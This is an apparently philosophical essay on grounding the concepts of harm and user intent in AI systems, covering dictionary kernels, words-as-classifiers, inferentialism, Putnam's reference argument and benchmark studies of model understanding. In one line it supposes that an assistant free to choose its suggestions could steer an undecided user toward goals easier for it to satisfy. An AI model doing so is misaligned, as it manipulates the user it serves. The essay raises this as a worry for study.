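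These figures probably understate what a real learner needs. Because the method ignores grammatical words, "safe: without harm" and "harmful: with harm" both become a single arrow from "harm". An arrow records that a definition depends on a word, but the definition may still be too vague to teach the meaning. The method also simplifies by using only each word's first meaning. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) tried to address this in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, using software that translates each definition into a network of concepts with numbered senses, so that "admonish" meaning warn is separate from "admonish" meaning scold. Across eight dictionaries, the kernels were larger than with plain words. But the translation failed for many definitions, and where several had the same label, the researchers again kept only the first.

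A MinSet also leaves Harnad's original question open, because something other than a definition has to connect the primitives to the world. People have proposed at least four ways to do this, with different consequences for the concepts of harm and intent.

### Stopping at perception

Harnad's group holds that the chain stops at words people learn by perceiving and acting. A child learns "hot" by touching things and finding out which ones hurt. In principle, only one MinSet has to be learned this way, and every other word can inherit its reference through definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think that people have to begin with experience but then mix experience and definition throughout their lives, rather than learning a language in two separate stages.

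A being has a personal ontology if all of its concepts are ultimately defined in terms of what it perceives. The input to perception is light on the retina, vibrations in the ear, pressure on the skin and so on for a human, and text for an assistant that only processes text.

Engineers have built small personal ontologies with the words-as-classifiers model, in which the meaning of a word is a trained classifier. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* (Kennington and Schlangen, 2025) describes how it works. When someone calls an object "the red box", the object's visual features become a positive example for each word in the phrase. Objects that people described without those words become negative examples. After training, the classifier for "red" takes the features of a new object and returns a probability that "red" fits it.

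To interpret a phrase, the system multiplies the probabilities that the words' classifiers give for each object. Suppose the classifiers for "red" and "box" give 0.9 and 0.8 for a red box, 0.9 and 0.1 for a red ball, and 0.1 and 0.8 for a blue box. The products are 0.72, 0.09 and 0.08, so the system picks the red box. This avoids Harnad's merry-go-round because the input to "red" is a camera's measurements, not more words. It also needs little data. Kennington and Schlangen mention a robot that often learned a word from a single use, with several camera frames of the object.

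But multiplying doesn't work for every phrase. For "fake knife", it would pick out the object that best fits both words, but a fake knife is not a knife. Kennington and Schlangen acknowledge that combining words is a weakness of the model, because it trains each word more or less independently. They also note that most work on the model has dealt with visible objects.

A harm classifier trained on pictures of blood, bruises and crying children would flag vaccinations as harmful, because they make children cry, and miss many paracetamol overdoses, which often cause few symptoms on the first day. Better sensors would help with the overdoses, since a blood test can detect liver damage before a child looks ill. But whether something is harmful depends partly on what would otherwise have happened, which no sensor can record.

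Probes are classifiers too, and Kennington and Schlangen point out how similar they are to word classifiers. But a word classifier that uses camera input works from measurements of the object itself, whereas a probe on a model that has only read text works from activations produced by descriptions. A harm probe's connection to actual injuries therefore depends on how those descriptions came about.

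Perception may work better for intent. Harnad's group suggest that we learn a word for a private state such as "glee" from people who look, act and have reason to feel gleeful. An assistant has something similar when it tries an interpretation and the user replies "no, I meant the infant syrup". Harnad would object that exchanging text is not the kind of contact with the world he means. A more practical worry is that the user's reaction is evidence of whether she is satisfied, and she can be satisfied without getting what she intended. For example, a parent may well thank an assistant that confidently states the wrong dose.

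Dictionaries offer mixed evidence on whether chains of definitions end in what people can see and touch. If they did, we might expect the words at the bottom to be the most concrete. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues compared their networks with ratings of how concrete words are, how often people use them and how early they learn them. Core words were the most frequent and the earliest learned, which fits the idea that they come first. But they were less concrete than the satellites, and about as concrete as the words outside the kernel. Goulet and colleagues found that as they reduced their sense-numbered networks, the remaining concepts became more abstract, though plain-word networks of the same dictionaries showed no obvious trend.

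I think this is evidence against the simple view that every chain ends at an object someone can point to. Chains could still end in perception, because children may learn abstract words such as "good" and "more" from experience. The differences were also small, and many rare words had no ratings.

### Stopping at the physical facts

A personal ontology is limited to the information that reaches one being, while a universal ontology includes every fact about the universe, whether or not anyone perceives it. A wax apple may fit someone's visual concept of an apple, but not a concept that depends on what the thing is made of. The main appeal of stopping at the physical facts is that they give us a standard for judging when a concept that depends on perception is wrong.

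We can compare the two kinds of concept by treating each concept as a set of possible states of the world. The parent's concept of her daughter looking ill corresponds to the states in which the child would look ill to her, and the concept of liver failure to those in which the child's liver is failing. The parent's impression is a good guide to the liver to the extent that the likely states in one set are also in the other, which they often aren't on the first day after an overdose.

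Many universal concepts overlap with any given personal one, and someone has to decide which is the right translation. The universal concept that fits the parent's concept perfectly is the set of states in which she would think her child is ill. This is not the best choice, because an assistant could avoid those states by reassuring her. She cares about her child's actual health, but comparing the sets doesn't identify this as the better translation.

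No real system can look up every fact about the universe, so a universal ontology can serve as a standard of correctness but not as a working set of concepts. Even with all the facts, the definitions would be hard to write. In *Deep Lexical Semantics*, Hobbs (2007) uses defining verbs of motion in terms of quantum mechanics as an example of the wrong way to describe what words mean. He thinks the underlying theory should reflect the ontology already implicit in everyday language. His examples include a salary that reached $75,000 and a variable in a program that goes from 1 to 100. These would be hard to define in terms of physics because they share no pattern of particle positions with a person reaching her desk, but the everyday concept of moving from one point to another covers all three.

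One reply from logic starts by supposing that two worlds with exactly the same physical facts, including facts about everyone's brains and behaviour, can't differ in who suffers harm. In that case, Padoa's method can't show that harm is undefinable in physical terms. If some theory in first-order logic implied that harm depends on the physical facts in this way, Beth's theorem would guarantee that a definition exists. But the definition might have to list every physical way of hurting a person and every physical arrangement that amounts to a custom of tipping waiters.

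A record of everything that actually happens isn't enough to define harm, because it leaves out what would have happened if the assistant had given the correct dose. To work that out, we also need the laws of nature. We also have to choose which alternative to use as the default for comparison, because the laws of nature don't determine that.

The parent's intent presumably depends on physical facts about her brain. To find out which ones, neuroscientists would need many recordings from times when they knew what she intended. They would probably learn this by asking her, so they would need the everyday concept of intent before they could define intent physically.

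### Stopping at a few universal concepts

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka proposed that a small number of concepts, called semantic primes, are basic to all human languages. Nobody can define them in simpler terms, but they are enough to define everything else. *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) puts the number at 64.

If "someone", "do", "happen", "bad" and "because" are primes, harm might be defined as "someone did something, and because of this something bad happened to someone else". This definition is short and would translate easily, but "bad" takes the place of wellbeing in the longer chain, and the comparison with a default is left implicit in "because". The definition also counts a fair defeat at chess as harm. The chain for intent is even shorter. If "want" is a prime, "she intends to bring the fever down" reduces almost immediately to "she wants this", which gives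 the assistant no way to tell what this parent wants.

Hobbs offers a more elaborate stock of basic concepts. He proposes a few abstract theories, of systems, scales, change, causation and level of detail, and builds the meanings of words from them. His general pattern for a verb such as "move" is

cause(a, change(at(b, c), at(b, d))),

which reads: a causes b to change from being at c to being at d. The points c and d can be places, but they can also be prices or states of mind. Hobbs doesn't expect to find exact definitions for many words. He expects to find many separate conditions, some of them necessary for a word to apply and others sufficient, which together narrow down its meaning.

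"Damage" is one of Hobbs's examples, and it applies well to the liver. A damaged thing no longer fulfils its function in a system that has goals. Damage can be serious because it impairs that function or because it is expensive to repair, and the two are independent. A fault that stops a car from running may cost almost nothing to fix, while one that makes it run a little unevenly may be very expensive.

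If we fit harm to the pattern for "move", so that a causes someone's wellbeing to change from one point on a scale to a lower one, we miss harms that involve no drop. If a child would have recovered by morning, but a wrong dose keeps her as ill as she was, the dose has harmed her without lowering her wellbeing. To include such cases, we would have to replace the earlier point on the scale with the point she would otherwise have reached, which brings back the default.

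Researchers disagree about whether a small set of concepts can be enough to represent meaning. *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, a thesis on how computers can interpret compound nouns, criticises early language programs for relying on small sets of primitives, such as the 70 in a parser by Yorick Wilks. It accepts that some finite set could represent meaning, but argues that the set would need at least thousands of primitives.

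The MinSets, with several hundred to about 1,400 words, lie in between but don't settle the disagreement. Dictionary editors don't try to use as few basic words as possible, so someone who did might manage with fewer. On the other hand, the count leaves out grammatical words and is made without checking whether the definitions are any good.

Even a perfect list of primes would only show which concepts have no definition. We would still have to explain what makes "bad" refer to bad things. If humans are born with these concepts, evolution might be part of the explanation, but an AI system doesn't share that history.

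### Stopping at someone's judgement

A system can also end the chain of definitions by deferring to people, so that harm is whatever a certain person or community judges to be harm. People often defer to others in the same way. The parent can worry about liver damage without knowing how a doctor would diagnose it, because she is willing to let the doctor decide.

Deference suits the parts of the harm chain that depend on practices, such as tipping and consent. A person who knows the local custom can settle whether a waiter who gets no tip has been harmed, but biology can't. Deference also lets the system's concept change along with people's when they start to recognise a new kind of harm, so nobody has to rewrite a definition.

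People's judgements can be wrong. In the late 1950s, doctors gave pregnant women thalidomide, which they believed was safe, and it caused severe birth defects. If harm were whatever doctors judge to be harm, the drug would have become harmful only when they changed their minds. We could instead define harm as what doctors would judge to be harm if they knew all the relevant facts, which gives the right answer for thalidomide. But then the chain no longer stops at a judgement that anyone has made, and the system has to work out the facts and predict how people would judge them.

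We also have to choose whose judgement counts. A doctor, a lawyer and a child's parent may disagree about whether a treatment with painful side effects harmed the child, and a vote would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

Deference is more natural for intent, because the user usually knows her own goal better than anyone else does. If the assistant asks "do you want the dose for a child who has had none today?" and she says yes, her answer normally settles what she meant. But she may agree without reading the question carefully. And if she hasn't yet decided what she wants, an assistant that is free to choose its suggestions could steer her towards goals that are easier for it to satisfy.

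Deference can't be the only stopping point, even if the people an assistant defers to never make mistakes. To defer to the parent's judgement, the assistant needs a state that refers to the parent and another that refers to her judgement, rather than to the words on its screen. If those states also got their reference by deference, the assistant would need further states that refer to whoever it deferred to, and the regress would start again. The people it defers to also need concepts of their own. If every doctor judged harm only by asking other doctors, none of them would be any help.

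Different branches of a definition can stop in different ways. Kennington and Schlangen describe an earlier proposal by Schlangen for a system that keeps a "concept file" for each word. The file can contain a definition, a place in a classification, a perceptual classifier and information about how people use the word. A learner who has never seen a zebra can begin with "like a horse with stripes" and add the classifier later. In a file for harm, "liver" could lead to a blood test, "pain" to the child's face and what she says, and "consent" to a court's judgement. A file for intent could combine what the user does, what she has corrected before and what she says when the assistant asks.

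Such a file would need a rule for cases in which its entries disagree, as when the child looks well and the parent is satisfied but the blood test is alarming. It would also need revision. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, Harnad writes that all categories outside logic and mathematics are approximate, whether people learn them from experience or from definitions, and that new cases may force us to change them.

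## Can a concept get its meaning from the inferences it takes part in?

Perception, physics, semantic primes and deference are all ways out of a circle of definitions, but according to conceptual role semantics, we may not need one. The theory holds that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of inferences, including those that support applying it and those that follow from applying it. Someone who has the concept of harm treats liver damage as evidence of harm, and treats harm as a reason to stop, warn or compensate. She doesn't need to define harm, and her inferences can form a circle.

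The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars developed an influential version of this view in the 1950s. He pointed out that many good inferences don't depend on logical form. For example, we can infer "her liver is in danger" from "she drank ten times the dose", and someone who sees no connection between the two hasn't fully grasped what a dose is. His account also includes moves into language, from seeing something to reporting it, and moves out of language, from a decision to an action.

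Robert Brandom developed this into a theory called inferentialism in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He argues that a person who asserts something commits herself to what follows from it and has to give reasons for it if someone challenges her. He contrasts her with a parrot that squawks "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't conclude that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green. A harm probe is like the parrot in that it may score every injury correctly, but the rest of the network doesn't use the score.

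A few rules give an idea of the roles of harm and intent.

| | Harm | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for it | If a child's liver is damaged after a large dose, the dose probably harmed her. | If a user asks how to do something, she probably intends its usual result. |
| Evidence against it | If an action left someone no worse off than she would otherwise have been, it didn't harm her. | If a user is certain that a result is impossible, she doesn't intend it. |
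| What follows | If you are harming someone, stop. If something is about to harm her, warn her. If you harmed her through carelessness, compensate her. | If a user intends a result, she will probably take the steps she thinks it needs. If your help would defeat her goal, tell her first. |

All of these rules have exceptions. A surgeon shouldn't stop halfway through an operation because the incision is damaging the patient's skin. The rules also use other concepts, such as carelessness and belief, which have inferential roles of their own.

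Philosophers disagree about whether a concept's inferential role consists of the inferences a thinker actually makes or the ones she ought to make. Suppose an assistant infers from "the user sounds calm" that nobody has been harmed. If its actual inferences fix its concept, the assistant has a different concept and hasn't made a mistake about harm. Brandom avoids this result by holding that a community's norms determine which inferences are correct. On his view, the assistant has misapplied the community's concept.

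Another difficulty is deciding which inferences count. If all of them do, a doctor and a parent never mean the same thing by "harm", and an assistant's concept of harm changes whenever it learns about a drug's side effects. Some defenders of the view count only a core set of inferences, and others say two concepts can share a meaning if their inferential roles are similar, but there is no agreed way to decide which inferences are core or how similar the roles must be.

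### Do language models have concepts of this kind?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that concepts in these models do get meaning from the inferences they take part in, though imperfectly. They were replying to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had imagined an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. The octopus could chat about coconuts but couldn't recognize one. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean.

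Piantadosi and Hill object that this assumes meaning depends on reference. We can think about an aphid-sized accordion, though none exists. We also know what a postage stamp is, even though a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. It would still be a stamp because of its role, which is that people pay for it so that a letter gets delivered. Similarly, the equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them, and most people who use it can say little more about what forces are. Harm resembles the postage stamp, since an overdose and a stolen wallet share no physical feature that makes them both harmful.

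Piantadosi and Hill think predicting text can produce such roles because people's concepts generated the text, so a model can recover some of the structure of those concepts from it, as we can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They cite studies in which researchers used word vectors to place things on a scale from "safe" to "dangerous", found much of the arrangement of colours in a model trained only on text, and matched the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary. Because roles are relations between internal states, Piantadosi and Hill also conclude that nobody can tell from a model's architecture or training data alone which meanings it has.

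In 2022, they listed things people have that models lacked, including knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words. An assistant needs this knowledge to have the concept of user intent.

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, goes further and argues that Harnad's grounding problem doesn't arise for language models. Following Brandom's account of public language, he holds that "This is a dog" has a meaning and "tkr br drkg" has none because English speakers have norms for using the first and not the second. Their norms also establish that "dog" refers to dogs, so Gubelmann sees no further puzzle about how the word connects to the animal. The norms leave patterns in what people write, which a model can learn. He extends the octopus story to show how much a model could learn this way. If the octopus also listened to two islanders who talk only about fighting off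 bears with sticks, it could give good advice to someone facing a bear, without ever having encountered a stick.

Gubelmann thinks Harnad's problem arises within Jerry Fodor's theory that people think in an unconscious inner language. No community uses that language's symbols, so something other than shared norms would have to give them meaning. But neural networks aren't built from symbols, and Gubelmann sees no reason to think they contain an inner language. Fodor argued for an inner language on the grounds that people can produce endlessly many new sentences and reason systematically. Gubelmann found no solid evidence that language models can do either, though he accepts that he would have to reconsider his argument if decisive evidence for an inner language appeared. He relied partly on work from 2023, so his assessment of models' reasoning may already be out of date.

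His account of public language works well for what an assistant writes. If it writes "this dose is harmful", the sentence is about harm because of what the English word means, whatever happened inside the network. But a developer who wants to monitor or steer the assistant needs to know what its internal states are about. A neuron that detects edges can pass Harding's test for representation without being a word in an inner language, and so could a harm state. So even if Gubelmann is right about Fodor, the question of what such states refer to is still open.

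*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) agrees that models draw on content that people have already connected to the world, but describes this as a kind of parasitism that gets around the grounding problem without solving it. For example, doctors follow the norms for "liver damage" by looking at blood tests, whereas a model trained on text has only what doctors wrote afterwards.

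### The same sentences about different things

Piantadosi and Hill also hold that someone whose concepts stand in the right relations can determine what those concepts refer to. Hilary Putnam had argued against this around 1980 by showing that we can change what every word refers to without changing the truth of any sentence.

Suppose the world contains only an overdose, a vaccination and a bedtime story. The language has a name for each and two predicates, "is harmful" and "calls for a warning". Only the overdose is harmful. The overdose and the vaccination both call for a warning, the vaccination because it will leave the child's arm sore. We now change what the names and predicates refer to, replacing the overdose with the vaccination, the vaccination with the story, and the story with the overdose.

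| Expression | Usual reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the overdose" | the overdose | the vaccination |
| "the vaccination" | the vaccination | the story |
| "the story" | the story | the overdose |
| "is harmful" | applies to the overdose | applies to the vaccination |
| "calls for a warning" | applies to the overdose and the vaccination | applies to the vaccination and the story |

"The overdose is harmful" is true on the usual reading. It is also true on the shifted reading, because there "the overdose" refers to the vaccination and "is harmful" applies to the vaccination. "The story calls for a warning" is false on both readings, and the general rule "whatever is harmful calls for a warning" is true on both.

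The same thing works for any number of objects. Let I(n) be what a name n refers to on the usual reading, let I(P) be the set of things to which a predicate P applies, and let π be the replacement. The shifted reading is

I′(n) = π(I(n)) and I′(P) = {π(x) : x ∈ I(P)}.

Since π never maps two objects to the same object, I′(n) is in I′(P) exactly when I(n) is in I(P). So every simple sentence has the same truth value under I′ as under I, as does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and" or "or". The same holds for sentences with "all" and "some", because π reaches every object. With three objects, there are six readings, including the usual one, and with ten there are more than three million.

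If the true sentences stay the same, so do the inferences that lead from truths to truths. An assistant could therefore get every inference between sentences about harm right even if its word "harmful" applied to the vaccination. Adding sentences about what would otherwise have happened doesn't prevent this, because Putnam's full argument also changes what words refer to in every possible world.

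Putnam's argument doesn't depend on two words having almost the same role, as the swap of "left" and "right" in the driving directions did. "Is harmful" and "calls for a warning" have different roles, but the shift still works because it changes both what the names refer to and what the predicates apply to. Matching the vocabularies of two languages shows that roles are distinctive enough to pair French words with English ones, but it doesn't answer Putnam, because what the words refer to could have shifted in both languages together. Piantadosi and Hill also mention that a text-trained model could align its colour terms with real colours after a few examples, but there the examples supplied the connection between words and colours that the roles lacked.

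A complete shift in reference should worry a developer less than it might seem to, because it doesn't change what an assistant writes. A parent who reads "this dose is harmful" gets the same warning on either interpretation. Interpretations that fit almost all the sentences are more dangerous. If the assistant's concept of harm is actually a concept of alarming wording, it will judge most overdoses correctly but fail to recognize the harm in a calmly worded answer with a misplaced decimal point. Testers can find a near miss by looking for cases like this one, although checking sentences can't reveal a complete shift.

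### What could rule out the shifted readings?

Causal links are one possible explanation of how a word or internal state refers to something. An overdose leads to a blood test, which leads to a doctor's report containing the word "overdose". A vaccination doesn't usually lead to these events, so the word refers to overdoses. The causal link can also run from an internal state to events in the world. If a state inside a system that controls an infusion pump regularly stops overdoses, it would be unreasonable to say that the state is about something unrelated, such as bedtime stories.

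Putnam replied that a causal theory is only more theory, because the word "causes" can be reinterpreted too. David Lewis and others answered that this confuses a fact with a statement of it. The causal link itself fixes the reference of "overdose", whether or not anyone describes it in words that Putnam could reinterpret. This answer seems right, and Sellars's followers can use it, since the moves into and out of language that he describes already involve contact with things. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that even inferentialism has to ground meanings in some interaction with the world. But anyone who accepts the answer must give up the idea that inferences between sentences are enough. The answer also leaves open which of a word's many causes is its referent, which is the subject of causal and historical theories of reference.

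Lewis added another constraint, naturalness. He held that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things, and that words refer to the more natural properties among those that fit what people say. In a world of millions of objects, a shifted "harmful" might apply to a few vaccinations, bridges and sandwiches. Lewis could dismiss that reading because these things share no real similarity.

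Naturalness does more to fix what "liver" refers to than what "harm" refers to. Harm depends partly on consent and custom, so its cases don't form a natural group. Tissue damage is a more natural property that fits many of the standard examples of harm. A system with a strong preference for natural properties might therefore learn a concept of tissue damage instead, and count tattoos as harm but not theft. Similarly, the simplest property that fits most cases of user intent may be what the user typed.

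Some philosophers accept that reference is indeterminate. W. V. Quine argued that we can say what a word refers to only relative to a choice of translation. Donald Davidson compared the alternative readings to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers for the same temperatures. On this view, an assistant can still be wrong, for example if it asserts "the vaccination is harmful" in the three-object world, where that sentence is false on every reading. Near misses are also still a concern, because they differ from the usual reading on actual cases.

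### Do models use the concepts they can define?

So far we have assumed that each concept has a definite inferential role in a model. But if a model defines harm correctly and fails to recognise a case that plainly fits its definition, it is unclear which role gives the concept its meaning.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps of this kind in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They first argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways, and a few good questions can rule out all of them. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when she defines a haiku and when she writes one.

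"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels examples and definitions as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions for which any human interpretation that agrees with f* on the set also agrees with it everywhere else. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on a keystone but not everywhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades that hid the absence of real buildings. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

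Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, asking seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models then had to classify examples, write new ones under extra constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. In classification, the models gave wrong answers about 27.5% of the time. The published failure rate is 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that random guessing would score 1.

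A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticises the doubling but mistakenly halves the writing and editing rates, which the study never doubled. Its more important criticism is that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so we don't know how much worse the models are than people.

Some failures may also have little to do with the concepts. Two models failed every writing task in game theory, but some of these tasks required all the payoffs in a table to be different. The psychological biases are closer to harm and intent, because they concern what people think and want. For these biases, the models failed at most 27% of the writing tasks but misclassified between 31% and 41% of posts from an online forum. The correct label for each post was the majority view of three psychologists, and some posts may have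 been borderline.

A model could also have a mistaken concept that it applies consistently. To test for this, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query to say which of its own answers were examples. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and o3-mini, which is trained to reason before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time. But this consistency doesn't guarantee skill, since DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself only about 2% of the time and still failed 52% of the editing tasks.

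Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models. The closest test is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which used visual puzzles instead of word concepts. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had to write the rule as a program, classify pairs, create a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a second grid to a first.

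The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, by producing the missing grid, but passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58%. They passed all five on 1% to 8% of the 50 puzzles written for the study. Part of the drop comes from requiring success on all five tasks, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59% of the time.

Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task, to separate inconsistency from ordinary variation between runs. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given one task five times. Without the task of creating a pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. So on these puzzles, most of GPT-5.4's failures look like variation between runs, not a gap between stating a rule and using it. Beger and colleagues also report that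 when a model's program was correct but another of its answers was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. This adds little evidence, because a wrong answer will nearly always contradict a correct program.

The results on near misses are more worrying. On the new puzzles, the five models accepted 47% to 71% of people's incorrect solutions. Such solutions often come from applying a similar but wrong rule, much as an assistant might apply the concept of alarming wording instead of the concept of harm.

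Judging a definition is different from producing one. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, showed five models 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with versions that software had altered by deleting a phrase or replacing words. Most of the models spotted the altered definitions but also rejected many correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to make the opposite mistake, noticing a problem but accepting the definition anyway.

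All these experiments test whether a model can tell when a concept applies, but none tests whether it then acts as the concept requires, which is the part of harm's role that protects people. A tester could ask an assistant to define harm and to judge the answer with the misplaced decimal point. In a separate conversation, she could pose as a parent about to give that dose and see whether the assistant warns her. For intent, she could check that the assistant recognises the goal of bringing down a fever, then ask it for help with something that would defeat that goal.

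## Can a model trained on text refer to things in the world?

Causal links to the world can rule out Putnam's shifted readings, but a model trained only on text is linked to things like livers and injuries only indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Philosophers disagree about whether indirect links are enough for reference and, if they aren't, what else a model would need.

### The octopus that answers messages

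The best-known argument that a model trained on text can't refer to things in the world is Bender and Koller's 2020 story of an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islanders. Once the octopus has learned which signals tend to follow which, it cuts the cable and starts answering the islanders itself. They take its messages to be about coconuts and trees, but the octopus has no way of connecting the signals with either.

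The argument behind the story goes roughly like this:

1. An expression gets its meaning from what speakers intend to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. A system trained only on text receives expressions and nothing else.
3. No system can work out speakers' intentions from expressions alone if it can't form guesses about them and test the guesses.
4. So a system trained only on text can't learn what expressions mean.

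Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be found out, for example when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and in their version of the story the islanders may never notice the switch. The argument still holds, because good advice about catapults could come from signals that relate only to other signals.

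Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the second step. What people write depends partly on what has happened to them, so their text carries traces of the world. For example, "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them. A model that learns the patterns in text therefore has an indirect causal link to the things people wrote about. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this link to the one most people have to enriched uranium. Few of us have been near any, but we can talk about it because we learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to people who had handled it.

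On Harnad's view, someone who hears about uranium differs from a text-trained model because she already knows words such as "metal" and "hot" from handling things, and the model has no words learned that way. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that models differ substantially from animals in depending completely on other people's contact with the world. The uranium case shows that we can borrow any one word, but it doesn't follow that a system could borrow all of them.

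However, a system can take all its words from other people without making the explanation of what they refer to circular. Its word "liver" refers to livers because the people who wrote the text it learned from used the word for livers they had examined. To reject this explanation, Harnad has to add that it must end inside the system that uses the word. In his dictionary example, a learner who has only the dictionary may refer to horses when she copies out the word for them, since the people who wrote the dictionary had seen horses. The example may seem to support Harnad because she can never find out which word refers to horses, but whether she can tell what a word refers to is a separate question from whether it refers to something. The next view depends on this distinction.

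### Borrowing words from a community

Saul Kripke gave the classic account of borrowed reference in lectures in 1970. Parents name a baby, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Each new speaker uses it for whoever the previous speaker used it for. Someone at the end of the chain can therefore refer to that person without knowing anything true about them.

In 2024, Mandelkern and Linzen argued that a language model can belong to the chain of speakers that connects a name to its bearer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject this conclusion but retell the main example. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved, and repeats this to her teacher. She has said something false about Peano. Her only belief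 about him is wrong, and she couldn't tell him from any other mathematician, but "Peano" still refers to him when she uses it because she got the name from people who use it for him.

Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a speaker's word refers to whatever her community's past use has tied it to, however little she knows about that thing. They add that training text consists of expressions with histories of use, whereas Bender and Koller suppose it consists of bare expressions. If a model belongs to the community that uses "Peano" to refer to the mathematician Peano, its "Peano" refers to him too.

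On Kripke's account, a speaker who picks up a word from others must also intend to keep the reference it already had. In his example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. He got the name from people who use it for the emperor, but he isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Similarly, a program that generates the password "liver-harm-42" uses two English words without saying anything about livers.

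Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can be very slight. It amounts to a general intention to be part of the linguistic community, and most people couldn't describe it if asked. They acknowledge that they have no clear argument that models have even this intention, but they also see none that models can't have it.

We could look in a model's behaviour for the nearest thing to an intention to defer to other speakers. An assistant that misuses "overdose" and then changes its usage when a doctor corrects it behaves much like a speaker who defers to others. The password generator doesn't do this. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether such a disposition counts as an intention or serves the same function without being one.

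### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have these intentions. They conclude that everything a language model writes is, strictly speaking, meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an imagined example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". The object is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone except Sita can see this, so they assume she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false, although it would be true on her listeners' interpretation. If so, her intention determined what she said.

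They find the same dependence in sentences such as "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", where "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. They then extend the point to all words. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which dialect she is speaking. But she can't mean whatever she likes, because in Toronto, for example, she would have no reason to expect anyone to think of a car.

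This could matter for the parent's question. Suppose the assistant replies with a figure for "the maximum dose". This could mean the most a child may take at once or in a day, and a parent who gives the daily maximum in one go will endanger her child. A pharmacist who wrote the same reply would have meant one or the other, but if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, there is no fact about which of the two the assistant's reply means.

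They don't demand that speakers think consciously about conventions. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and the first of these led her to speak. This connection between an internal representation and her words is all that her implicit intention amounts to. They give four main reasons why a language model can't have even that:

- The software that prepares text for a model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It does this by frequency and not by meaning, and the token "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or about cricket.
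- Engineers train the same kind of network on proteins and brain scans, and nothing tells a network which kind of data its numbers encode.
- Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are beliefs about tokens.
- A model usually picks its next token partly at random, and the options can lead to incompatible answers. When Sita chooses between two wordings, both express the same belief.

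None of these seems strong enough. The first is true only where the text enters the network. Each later layer mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the activation for "bat" in a sentence about caves differs from the one in a sentence about cricket. The second also applies to brains, since a neuron receives electrical and chemical signals with no label showing whether they began in the eye or the ear. The third applies to evolution, which selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants, but we still have neurons that detect edges. The fourth doesn't apply when an operator turns the randomness off.

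The remaining question is whether any state that leads a model to write "bat" is about animals. If one is, the model has an implicit intention by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard. The second premise therefore depends on the answer to the grounding problem and can't help settle that problem. The first premise may still be right, in which case a model's sentences get their meaning from its internal states, not directly from the community.

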